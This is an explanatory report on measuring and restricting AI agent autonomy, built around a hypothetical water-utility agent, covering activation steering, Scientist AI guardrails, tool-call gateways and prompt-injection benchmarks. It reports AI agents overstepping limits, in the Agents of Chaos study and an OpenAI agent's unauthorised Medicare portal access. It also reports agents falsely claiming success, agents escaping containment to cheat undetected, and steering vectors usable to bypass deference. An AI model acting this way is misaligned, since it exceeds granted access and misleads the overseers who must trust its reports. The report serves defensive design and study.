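*AS* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × *IR* + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (1 − *CR*), where *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1

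The formula doesn't include success. A test of it used the beer game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another. Language model agents played all four companies, with instructions based on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. Over 240 runs, the autonomy scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, with most near the top of that range. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, but had no clear association with costs for the factory or the wholesaler.

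Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is independent of capability. The experiment provides limited support for this conclusion, because the simulated user approved every request and consulting it could therefore never correct a bad order.

The score also depends on how finely an agent divides its work. If the utility assigns three tasks, and the agent adds three more and consults the operator on two, its score with equal weights is 0.58. If the agent splits the same work into 17 tasks of its own and asks the same two questions, its score rises to 0.88, although the operator has as much control as before.

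### Records of real use

People may use an agent differently from how its designers or testers expected. For a February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed complete Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual tool calls by customers' agents.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, meaning how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

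Duration is a crude measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn without being supervised any more closely. Anthropic also mentions an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and infers that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. But METR's figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. It is also for a 50% success rate, which gives users good reason to check on the agent sooner.

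People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both differences to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, instead of approving each step.

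That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. However, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who complete 750 sessions may have trusted agents more from the start. The figures also don't show whether a user watched a turn and saw nothing wrong or had left the room.

Of the individual tool calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

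Anthropic's model Claude produced these labels. When staff checked a sample, the labels were nearly always right where they indicated that no person was involved, but Claude sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was. The 73% is therefore an upper limit. Outsiders cannot check the labels because the data are private. Anthropic also sells the agents it is studying and uses the results to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action.

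The 0.8% figure needs similar care because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents. If the water agent reads its sensors 990 times and changes a pump speed ten times, only 1% of its calls would be irreversible, even if every change permanently released water from the tank. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and long software projects with many small edits make up a large part of the sample. We can therefore infer little from a low average about the few agents that control equipment.

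### Newer figures and other sources

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and in about 2% of sessions the average was over 100.

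This measure is more informative than the length of a turn, but it suits software work better than pump control. At the utility, setting the pump speeds would count as execution, and those decisions are the ones that can drain the tank. The study also leaves out use without a live conversation, much of which runs inside automated pipelines. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity, and it probably includes some of the most autonomous agents.

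Models also label the data in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which sorts 250,000 conversations by how much control the person keeps. One of its categories is an equal partnership "outperforming either alone". This category mixes control with performance, much as assisted evaluation does, and a transcript can't show how well the person or the AI would have done alone.

Surveys don't depend on a single provider. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) asked people who build agents how many steps their systems can take before a user has to respond. According to Stein, 68% limit their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer. These figures are self-reported, and a step can be anything from reading a file to making a payment.

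A utility could measure its own agent's autonomy better than any of these studies did, because it controls the whole system. The gateway can record every command, the pump controllers can record what happened next, and the control room can record when an operator intervened. From these records, the utility could calculate the longest period without human involvement and how much the tank level changed during it.

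Such records could also expose a gap in the specification. The water agent must stop for review after six speed changes. If it changes both pumps every hour, it reaches that limit in about three hours, but if it makes one change a day, it can go almost a week without a review. The utility would need to add a time limit to the checkpoint.

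## Can autonomy be adjusted inside the model?

The specification for the water agent restricts it from outside, through a gateway that blocks commands. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, published in September 2025, Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph of Harvard University propose changing the model from inside. They would use the numbers a model computes as it runs to measure how strongly it tends to act alone, then alter those numbers to reach a chosen setting. They call these controls "agency sliders".

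### The three dimensions and the mechanism

Boddy and Joseph want one slider for each of three dimensions of agency:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and decision patterns across tasks. A rigid water agent might always favour saving electricity, whatever the operator cares about that day.
- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking a person.
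- *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its approach when the first one fails.

They chose these because they appear most often in the literature on agency, and they don't claim that the three are sufficient.

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which its layers update in turn. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that estimates some property from an activation. They can also change what the model does by adding another list of numbers to the activation, which is called activation steering. Boddy and Joseph adapt both techniques from a dashboard that showed users a chatbot's internal estimate of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change it.

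Each slider would apply this step:

*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> ← *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> + α<sub>*d*</sub> *v*<sub>*d*,ℓ</sub>

Here *d* is the dimension, ℓ is the layer and *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation at that layer. The direction *v*<sub>*d*,ℓ</sub> comes from a "control probe" trained on multi-step scenarios, and α<sub>*d*</sub> sets how far to move the activation along it. A separate "reader probe" scores the dimension, and a feedback controller adjusts α<sub>*d*</sub> until the score reaches a target *s*\*<sub>*d*</sub> between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph would pick the layers where steering has the largest effect in tests. They would also scale the units so that an α of 1 moves the reader probe's score by one standard deviation on a fixed set of test cases.

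### One adjustment with numbers

Suppose an activation has only two numbers instead of thousands, and the utility wants to make its agent less independent. The reader probe is a weighted sum, which *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) writes as:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose *w* = (0.4, 0.2), *b* = −0.8 and *h* = (3, 1), and the score is already in standard deviations. The score is then 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.6, and the utility's target is −0.5.

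Let *v* = (2, 1). Adding *v* once raises the score by 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. The score has to fall by 1.1, so α is −1.1 and the new activation is:

(3, 1) − 1.1 × (2, 1) = (0.8, −0.1)

Its score is 0.32 − 0.02 − 0.8 = −0.5, as intended. The agent then reads new tank levels, and the activation before steering becomes (3.5, 2), which scores 1.0. With α still at −1.1, the score would be −0.1, so the controller must lower α to −1.5.

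Whether the score reaches its target depends on the type of controller. If the controller set α to half the remaining error, the score in the first step would settle at about 0.23 instead of −0.5, because α would shrink as the error did. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) shows that common steering methods leave this kind of error, and proposes adding a term that accumulates past errors. Boddy and Joseph don't specify which type of controller they would use.

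A more basic problem is that, in this example, adding *v* changes the score by 1 because of how *w* and *v* are defined, whatever happens to the agent's behaviour. The controller could hit its target exactly while the agent consulted the operator no more than before. Testing whether a slider works therefore requires experiments on behaviour. Boddy and Joseph report none, and say that their approach "requires empirical validation".

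### What happens when researchers steer agents

The closest test so far comes from Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap steered an open model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, towards five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The model attempted 50 tasks of up to five turns each, with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user. The table shows the effect of the autonomy vector. (Yap's α is a plain multiplier, without the calibration that Boddy and Joseph propose.)

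| α | Questions to the user per task | Other tool calls per task | Tasks with no tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At α = 2 the model almost stopped asking questions and made seven times as many other tool calls. This is good evidence that steering can change how independently a model acts. But the usable range was narrow, and at α = 5 the model stopped using tools. At α = 1 it asked more questions than it did without steering, though this could be chance. Yap tested only positive values, so the experiment doesn't show whether subtracting the vector would make an agent consult people more, as a cautious utility would want.

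The other vectors are stronger evidence against separate controls. The persistence vector reduced the number of turns the model took, and the deference vector made it ask the user less often. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly act on a single axis, from deferring to the user to acting alone, even though they point in nearly unrelated directions inside the model.

Yap's scoring may exaggerate this overlap. It counts a run as autonomous if the model asks no questions, so a model that has stopped working altogether gets the maximum autonomy score. The persistence vector mostly suppressed questions without producing other actions. The deference vector came from prompts about following instructions literally, which isn't the same as asking for help.

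An accurate probe may also be useless for steering. Yap's probes for risk-taking and tool use predicted their labels about equally well, but only the tool-use vector redirected the model's behaviour. Boddy and Joseph partly anticipate this by separating the reader probe from the control probe. *RAPTOR* (2026), however, reports reliable control with directions from probes, so a probe's usefulness for steering may depend on the trait and how researchers train the probe.

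The autonomy vector worked when Yap applied it while the model was processing the prompt, but had no detectable effect when applied only while the model was generating text. If this holds for other models, a controller that corrects α halfway through an answer may have to wait for the next tool result for the correction to take effect. However, Yap's model has an unusual architecture and may not be typical.

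### Side effects and long runs

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce unnecessary tool calls in five open models. They steered the model's activations only when it was choosing what kind of step to take next, such as reasoning, running code or asking the user. Mistral-Small's tool calls per mathematics problem fell from 1.55 to 0.13, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 65.4%.

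The losses were larger where the model needed information from a person. When Chen and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B away from asking questions, its score for recovering details that the user had left out fell from 54.8 to 16.3. Steering it towards asking questions increased its tool calls slightly, from 3.77 to 4.20, but the score still fell from 54.8 to 15.5. A slider that makes the water agent ask more questions could therefore fill an operator's screen with them without making the agent better at finding out what it needs to know.

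The effectiveness of steering also depends on the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer, and can decline when conditions differ from those in training, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the problem to training examples whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions, which a single vector summarizes poorly. Developers can look for this warning sign by checking how well the examples agree before using the vector.

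There is less evidence from long runs. *REVEAL* (2026) derives steering directions from events in agents' past runs, and describes other recent methods that use successful and failed runs or correct drift as the agent moves from reasoning to acting. These methods target success and drift, not how often an agent consults someone. For robots, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recalculates the steering strength at every time step, much as Boddy and Joseph suggest. It caps the strength because stronger steering made the robot model worse at its task, but the cap may prevent the controller from reaching its target.

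One response is to steer only when a probe detects a problem, because constant steering can disturb behaviour that needed no correction (*Mind Your Own Role*, 2026). This would suit an agent that is usually cautious enough, but the utility would then depend on the probe, which could miss an important unauthorised pump start.

### What the sliders leave unchanged

Boddy and Joseph describe agency as a property of the system, but their sliders change only the model. The reader's score reflects some of the model's surroundings, because instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results affect the model's activations. But the score cannot reflect a setting that never appears in the text the model reads. If an engineer raised the gateway's limit on speed changes from 5 percentage points to 30, the next activation and the score could stay the same, although the agent could now do far more damage.

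A lower score also does not remove a permission. A steered model, like a better one, may try less often to start a pump without asking, but the gateway still has to block the remaining attempts.

The method also requires access to the model's activations. A utility that uses a model through a company's online service sends and receives text, so it could not install a slider unless the company offered one. Yap and Chen et al. both worked with open models, which they could run and modify themselves. Someone with this access could also make an agent more independent, and Yap warns that the vectors could be used to bypass deference that matters for safety.

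Boddy and Joseph argue that reading activations is more robust than monitoring outputs, since a deceptive model can choose what it writes. That may be right for simple deception. However, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that models can often tell when someone has disturbed their activations. With the strongest noise, most models reported a disturbance at least 95.9% of the time, while without noise no model did so more than 12.6% of the time. The experiment used random noise rather than steering vectors, but it is a reason to doubt that steering would go unnoticed.

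Another difficulty is that one standard deviation on the slider could be a large change in behaviour for a model whose scores vary widely on the test cases, but a trivial one for a model whose scores hardly vary. Boddy and Joseph expect that calibrating the slider in standard deviations will make a setting mean the same thing across models, and they hope regulators will use these units to set limits.

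### Low rigidity, low independence, high persistence

For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low preference rigidity, low independence and high persistence, the last "for reliability". Low independence makes sense for decisions such as starting a pump, but the other two settings are harder to justify.

Persistence means continuing despite obstacles, but in a control room some obstacles are deliberate. Suppose the water agent has to fill the north tank by six in the morning and the operator refuses to start another pump. A persistent agent might ask again every few minutes, or run the working pumps as fast as its limits allow. Low independence is supposed to restrain it, but a stuck agent must either try something else or ask for help, so the two settings conflict. Yap's definition of persistence even includes reluctance to escalate a problem to a person.

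Recent incidents make this a practical worry. Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. Nobody measured those agents' persistence with a probe, but containment plainly didn't make them stop.

Low rigidity should help an operator change the agent's priorities, but it might also make it easier for a malicious instruction in a work order to change them. A utility wants the agent to be flexible about which pump to use but not about keeping pressure above 20 psi. A single rigidity slider cannot provide both, but the specification can put the pressure limits in the gateway and leave the choice of pump to the agent. The system can also be reliable without a persistent model, because the conventional controller keeps the water moving if the agent gives up.

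### Scientist AI

Boddy and Joseph present the sliders as a way to reduce the risks that motivated another proposal, Scientist AI, while keeping some of the benefits of agents. Bengio and colleagues introduced Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. LawZero, the non-profit developing it, divides agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and aims to limit the first two while increasing intelligence.

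Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The design centres on a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so "the pump is safe" in a manual becomes "the manual's author wrote that the pump is safe", and the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. The training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Ordinary, auditable code around the Predictor provides any agency the system needs.

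That code can use the Predictor as a guardrail. It compares the odds of harm if an action goes ahead with the odds if the system does nothing, and blocks the action if it would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a threshold. Suppose the chance of dangerously low pressure is 0.1% if the water agent does nothing and 1% if it slows a pump. Slowing the pump raises the odds about tenfold, which adds 2.3 to their natural logarithm, so a threshold of 1 would block the change. The comparison suits a water network because doing nothing is sometimes more dangerous than acting.

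Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that both should be small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that.

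The bound depends on those assumptions and excludes much of what could go wrong at a utility, including errors caused by too little data or computing power, malicious instructions hidden in text, and unsafe behavior by agents built around the Predictor. For example, a Predictor trained on few records of old cast-iron mains could underestimate the chance of a burst. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls across the system.

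For a utility, the guardrail has a practical advantage over the sliders. It assesses proposed actions without access to the agent's activations, so it could check an agent that runs on another company's model. LawZero is still building the guardrail. Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 to train and evaluate the guardrail's core components, and in September LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

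## How can software around the model restrict what an agent does?

Ordinary code can restrict an agent by checking each tool call against written rules and either passing it on or blocking it. This works whichever model the agent uses. Agency sliders instead act on the model's activations, and the Scientist AI guardrail judges each action with a second learned model.

### One tool call from request to rollback

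Suppose the water agent tries to slow pump 2 from 80% to 75% of maximum speed. The model produces text that names a tool, `set_speed`, and gives values for its two parameters, the pump and the new speed. The utility's gateway could then handle the call in seven steps.

1. **Identity.** The gateway establishes which agent sent the call and which operator it is working for.
2. **Permission.** It looks up whether this agent may use `set_speed`. Under deny by default, it blocks any tool that nobody has listed.
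3. **Parameters.** It compares the values with fixed limits. The agent may control pump 2, and 75% is between 60% and 90%.
4. **State.** It reads the pump's present speed, the time of the last change, the pressure and the tank level. These readings come from the equipment, not from the agent's message.
5. **Execution.** It sends the command to the pump controller, then reads the speed back to confirm the change.
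6. **Log.** It records the request, the result of each check, the command and the speed that the pump reached.
7. **Rollback.** If the pump does something else, or an operating condition fails, the conventional controller returns both pumps to the schedule, though it can't bring back water that has already left the tank.

The gateway should finish one call before it starts the next, because if the agent sends calls for both pumps at once, each state check can miss the effect of the other call. It should also log each request before execution, since a crash partway through would otherwise leave the pump changed with no record. The tool should take a target speed rather than a reduction, because the harness may repeat a call after a network failure. Repeating "reduce pump 2 by 5 points" would lower the pump from 75% to 70%, whereas repeating "set pump 2 to 75%" would change nothing.

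### Why the checks are outside the model

Many developers write the same limits into the model's instructions, but an agent receives both commands and untrusted data as ordinary language, whereas conventional software keeps them apart. Mostafavi (2026) argues in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security, that any web page, email or message from another agent can therefore work as a command. If a work order contains the sentence "run pump 2 at full speed", the model has to guess whether it records what an engineer did last week or is an attempt to control the agent.

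*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) draws on a year of running an agent that works inside people's web browsers. Filters for malicious text make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out, and Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank and email. The alternative is to put the limits in code. Vardanyan founded the company that makes the agent, so the paper partly defends the company's own design, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

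Users often cannot set limits that software enforces. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), rules written by developers can run on software that gives the same answer every time, while rules written by end users usually remain plain language, which the model may not follow. An operator who types "never go below 60%" into a chat window may think this has set a firm limit when the model could still go below it.

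Rules enforced by code can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks tool calls against logical rules, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If an engineer enters the limits for pump 1 under pump 2, the gateway will consistently enforce the wrong limits. *ToolGuardian* recommends tests that exercise every rule, scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, and mutation tests, in which engineers break a rule to see whether the other tests fail.

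### Access control in a cloud network

Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a much larger gateway in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*. Their system controls more than 20 agents that help run a major cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres, where one badly configured device can cause a regional outage for millions of people.

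Each call has to pass five layers of rules. Any layer can block it, and the system refuses whatever the rules leave out.

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform | The caller must belong to an approved security group |
| Tool | The agent may use the service that maps the network, but not the one that connects to devices |
| Function | It may read a device's details, but not update the configuration |
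| Parameter | It may not enter an environment whose name begins with "prod" (for production, the live system) |
| Context | It may act only during an active incident, and on at most ten devices |

The parameter layer blocked more calls than any other. Malik and colleagues consider it essential because an agent that may "query devices" without further limits could list every device in the network. Similarly, at the utility, permission to use `set_speed` does little to limit an agent unless someone specifies which pumps and which speeds it covers.

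The second main element is a compound identity. An agent never acts on its own authority. Each call carries the identity of the person who delegated the work, the identity of the agent and the circumstances, and the agent gets only what all of them allow:

access = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the context permits

Suppose an operator may control pumps 1 to 4 and the water agent may control pumps 1 and 2. The agent can control pumps 1 and 2 when it works for this operator, but it can only read the sensors when it works for a trainee who may only read them. If the trainee's permissions didn't also limit the agent, the trainee could use it to control pumps that the utility doesn't let the trainee control directly.

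Agents cannot change the core platform or the network devices under any identity. When an agent finds a fault, it asks for a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Riskier changes need the approval of several people, and an agent cannot start that process. These limits keep improvised commands away from the devices, but an agent can still request the right playbook at the wrong moment. For example, a utility's playbook for refilling a tank would need to check that no crew is working on the main.

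The team responsible for each tool writes its rules in a short, readable text file. Colleagues must approve every change, a version-control system keeps the history, and approved changes take effect within 30 seconds. After the tool teams took over the rules from a central group, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. Human review also matters because an agent that could approve changes to its own policy file could give itself any permission within 30 seconds.

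An audit trail that cannot be changed links every action to the agent and to the person it acted for. Malik and colleagues credit this record with building confidence in the agents inside the organisation.

The system had no reported unauthorised writes (changes to a system or its data) over eight months. It blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges, but it also wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations, or about one of the 450 operations reported per day. Checking a call took 3.2 milliseconds on average, so delay is not a reason to avoid such checks.

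Agents had no permission to write to the most dangerous systems, so the count of zero unauthorised changes mostly confirms that this block worked. The count would also miss any harmful change that a badly written policy allowed, because that change would be authorised. Denials fell over time. Malik and colleagues attribute this to agents learning their boundaries, but teams loosening overly strict rules would have produced the same trend.

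The deployment showed that agents regularly try to use tools outside their scope because the model invents capabilities it doesn't have. Developers can't predict these inventions in order to list them as forbidden, and they don't need to if the software denies by default any tool that isn't explicitly allowed.

Malik and colleagues also list several limits. The delegating person needs an active session, which is awkward for incidents at night. Tool teams need enough security knowledge to write sound rules. The parameter rules match patterns of characters, not meanings. A rule against names beginning with "prod-" would miss a live environment called "main-east". A list of permitted names is safer because it rejects unexpected names, but no pattern of characters can express a condition such as "not while the tank is falling".

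Trust between agents is the hardest of these problems. Suppose a maintenance agent misreads a work order and records that pump 1 is out of service. The water agent reads the record and speeds up pump 2 to compensate. Both agents stay within their permissions, and the gateway receives a valid command. In this case the gateway could read pump 1's status directly from the pump, but many facts that agents exchange can't be checked against a sensor. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, note more generally that we can't infer how failures spread among two hundred agents from a guardrail that stabilises one.

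### Rule languages and their tests

Researchers have designed special languages for writing such rules. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), each rule in one of these languages, AgentSpec, has a trigger (the event that activates the rule), a predicate (the condition to test) and an enforcement (what to do about the result).

*Progent* (2025) focuses on privileges. Its rules use JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing which values data may contain. A rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions and can name a fallback for blocked calls. At the utility, a rule could allow `set_speed` to run pumps 1 and 2 at 60% to 90% speed and send any other call to the operator. *Progent* also has a language model write rules for each request and update them during the task, so an agent asked to pay one bill gets no permission to pay others.

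These automatic updates bring back some of the original problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the model updating the rules may read the same malicious text as the agent. *Progent* splits the update into two prompts, so an attacker would have to subvert both, but the protection still depends on a model's judgement. Rules written by hand avoid that dependence, but people can make mistakes when writing them. *Progent* tries to catch these mistakes with a tool that finds overlapping conditions.

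*NOMOS* (2026) starts from a policy in ordinary prose and compiles it into rules that software can verify before the agent runs.

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data that its tools return. They measure how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent still completes the user's task. The table shows the results of *NOMOS* for two of the four areas, with agents based on the open models Gemma and Llama.

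| Area and model | Successful attacks without rules | With rules, by the benchmark's count | With rules, harmful calls that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Gemma | 46.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Banking, Llama | 44.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Messaging, Gemma | 70.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Messaging, Llama | 59.0% | 10.5% | 0% |

The last two columns differ because the benchmark sometimes counts an attack that only changes what the agent writes, or a harmful call that the rules stopped.

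*NOMOS* reports failures that these zeros leave out. In the banking tasks, attackers could still divert payments to people the user had paid before. The rules allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks. In nine of Llama's office tests, the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. In one travel test, it emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, which the written policy did not forbid. The rules checked whether the recipient was acceptable but could not check whether the user wanted the payment or email.

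*Bounded Agents* (2026) compares *Progent* with APC, its own enforcement layer designed for agents that delegate work to other agents. Neither system let an attack through in the areas tested. Under attack, agents completed nearly as many tasks with APC (58.8% in banking and 86.7% in office work) as with *Progent* (59.7% and 88.5%).

*Bounded Agents* also includes a tougher test, which inserts the attacker's tool call into the run as though the attacker had taken over the model completely. A utility should test its gateway this way. If a test relies on planted instructions and a strong model ignores them, the gateway never has to block anything, and the test provides little evidence about the rules.

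Whether rules help or hinder ordinary work is less clear. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on parameters and database records can raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they stop it from corrupting a record it needs later. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* tested different checks and found no significant effect. The benefit probably depends on how often the agent makes mistakes that a simple rule can catch.

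### A rule for the water agent

The central limits from the utility's specification fit into a single rule with AgentSpec's three parts, written here in plain words:

```
TRIGGER      the agent calls set_speed(pump, new_speed)

PREDICATE    pump is 1 or 2
             new_speed is between 60% and 90%
             new_speed is within 5 points of the present speed
             new_speed is within 10 points of the schedule
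             the last change to this pump was at least 60 minutes ago
             the tank is at least 60% full

ENFORCEMENT  if every line is true, send the command and log it
             otherwise block it, leave the speed alone and log why
```

If pump 2 is running at 80% and the agent asks for 70%, the rule blocks the call because the change is 10 points. The rule applies whether the agent miscalculated, followed a planted instruction or had a good reason for the change.

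Suppose the tank is 62% full at ten in the evening. The schedule runs both pumps at 80%, which would fill the tank to 90% by six in the morning. To save electricity, the agent cuts both pumps to 75% at ten and to 70% at eleven. All four calls pass, and four changes are too few to trigger the operator's review. At six, the tank is only 63% full.

Between six and ten, customers use more water than the pumps deliver even at their scheduled speeds, and the tank's level falls by about 4 percentage points an hour. The gateway takes control away from the agent at 60%, but returning to the schedule doesn't keep the level high enough, because the staff who wrote it assumed the tank would start the morning at 90%. By ten the level is about 47%, below the 50% that the utility keeps for fires. The specification allowed the conventional controller two hours to reverse a fall, but a fixed schedule can't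 do that during the morning peak.

One more operating condition would close this gap by requiring the tank to be no more than 10 points below the level the schedule would have produced by that hour. The agent would break this condition by half past one, leaving the controller the rest of the night to refill the tank. The tank would reach about 79% by six and still hold about 63% at ten.

The new condition works because the tank level adds up the effects of everything the agent has done. Other systems have to record this history themselves, as Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor did by tracking an agent's accumulated state. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine whose rules can depend on earlier actions, gives the example of a ban on uploading any file that the agent copied from a sensitive one and has not rewritten since. The engine can enforce this rule precisely when the agent has separate tools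 for copying and writing files, but can only approximate it when the agent has only a general command line, because it then receives each action as a string of text.

### Sandboxes and the agents of *Agents of Chaos*

A gateway is useful only if the agent can't bypass it. If the water agent could also open a command line on a machine that stores the pump controllers' passwords, it could change the pumps' speed without calling `set_speed`. Engineers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and few connections to anything else. The water agent's sandbox should connect only to the gateway, which alone holds the passwords. *ActPlane* (2026) moves enforcement into the operating system because checks on tool calls may not catch what a program does after the agent starts it.

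*Agents of Chaos* shows that a sandbox offers much less protection when nothing inside it limits the agent. In this February 2026 study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' personal files. Inside that machine, it had an unrestricted command line, an email account and a chat server, with no limits on its tools. Agents could even edit the files containing their own operating instructions.

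The study documents eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used resources without limit. Some reported that a task was complete when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

One agent tried to protect a secret it had received by email. It had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its email client and falsely reported success without reliably checking whether the secret was gone. A narrow tool for deleting one message would have been safer than the broad access the agent used. Checking the system's state after the action would have exposed the false report.

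Several of the seven steps were missing in this experiment. A name on a chat server does not prove identity, so agents could mistake a stranger for their owner. The software passed the model's commands to the command line without checking permissions or parameters. Agents could also rewrite their own instruction files and remove any limits written there. The virtual machines did contain the damage to files, and an administrator can restore a virtual machine from a saved copy, but no one can make an email confidential again after someone has read it.

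The researchers were looking for failures and counted even a single example, so the study doesn't measure how often such agents fail. It also describes unsuccessful attempts to make the agents fail, including one where an agent refused to help forge an email. The models themselves provided some protection, but not enough to rely on.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent caused harm outside the company's own systems. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account. The model was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it struggled to find the figure, it gained non-public access to a statistics portal for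 Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files.

OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it responded.

The task required only published statistics, but no boundary at the edge of the network stopped the agent from sending live requests to real servers. A list of approved websites, the obvious parameter limit, might not have prevented the breach, because a portal that publishes Medicare statistics is a sensible source for them and could well have been on the list. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI has since adopted a stricter boundary and now trains its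 most advanced models on a stored copy of the web. An agent can still misbehave towards a stored page, but its requests do not reach an outside organisation's server. This suits training better than deployment, where many agents need current information.

A stopping rule might also have helped. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before it turned to the Medicare portal. The water agent's specification blocks all further commands after two forbidden requests within an hour. A similar rule could have ended this run after the earlier failed attempts, if OpenAI's software had recognised them as forbidden.

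The log existed, but nobody acted on it in time. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

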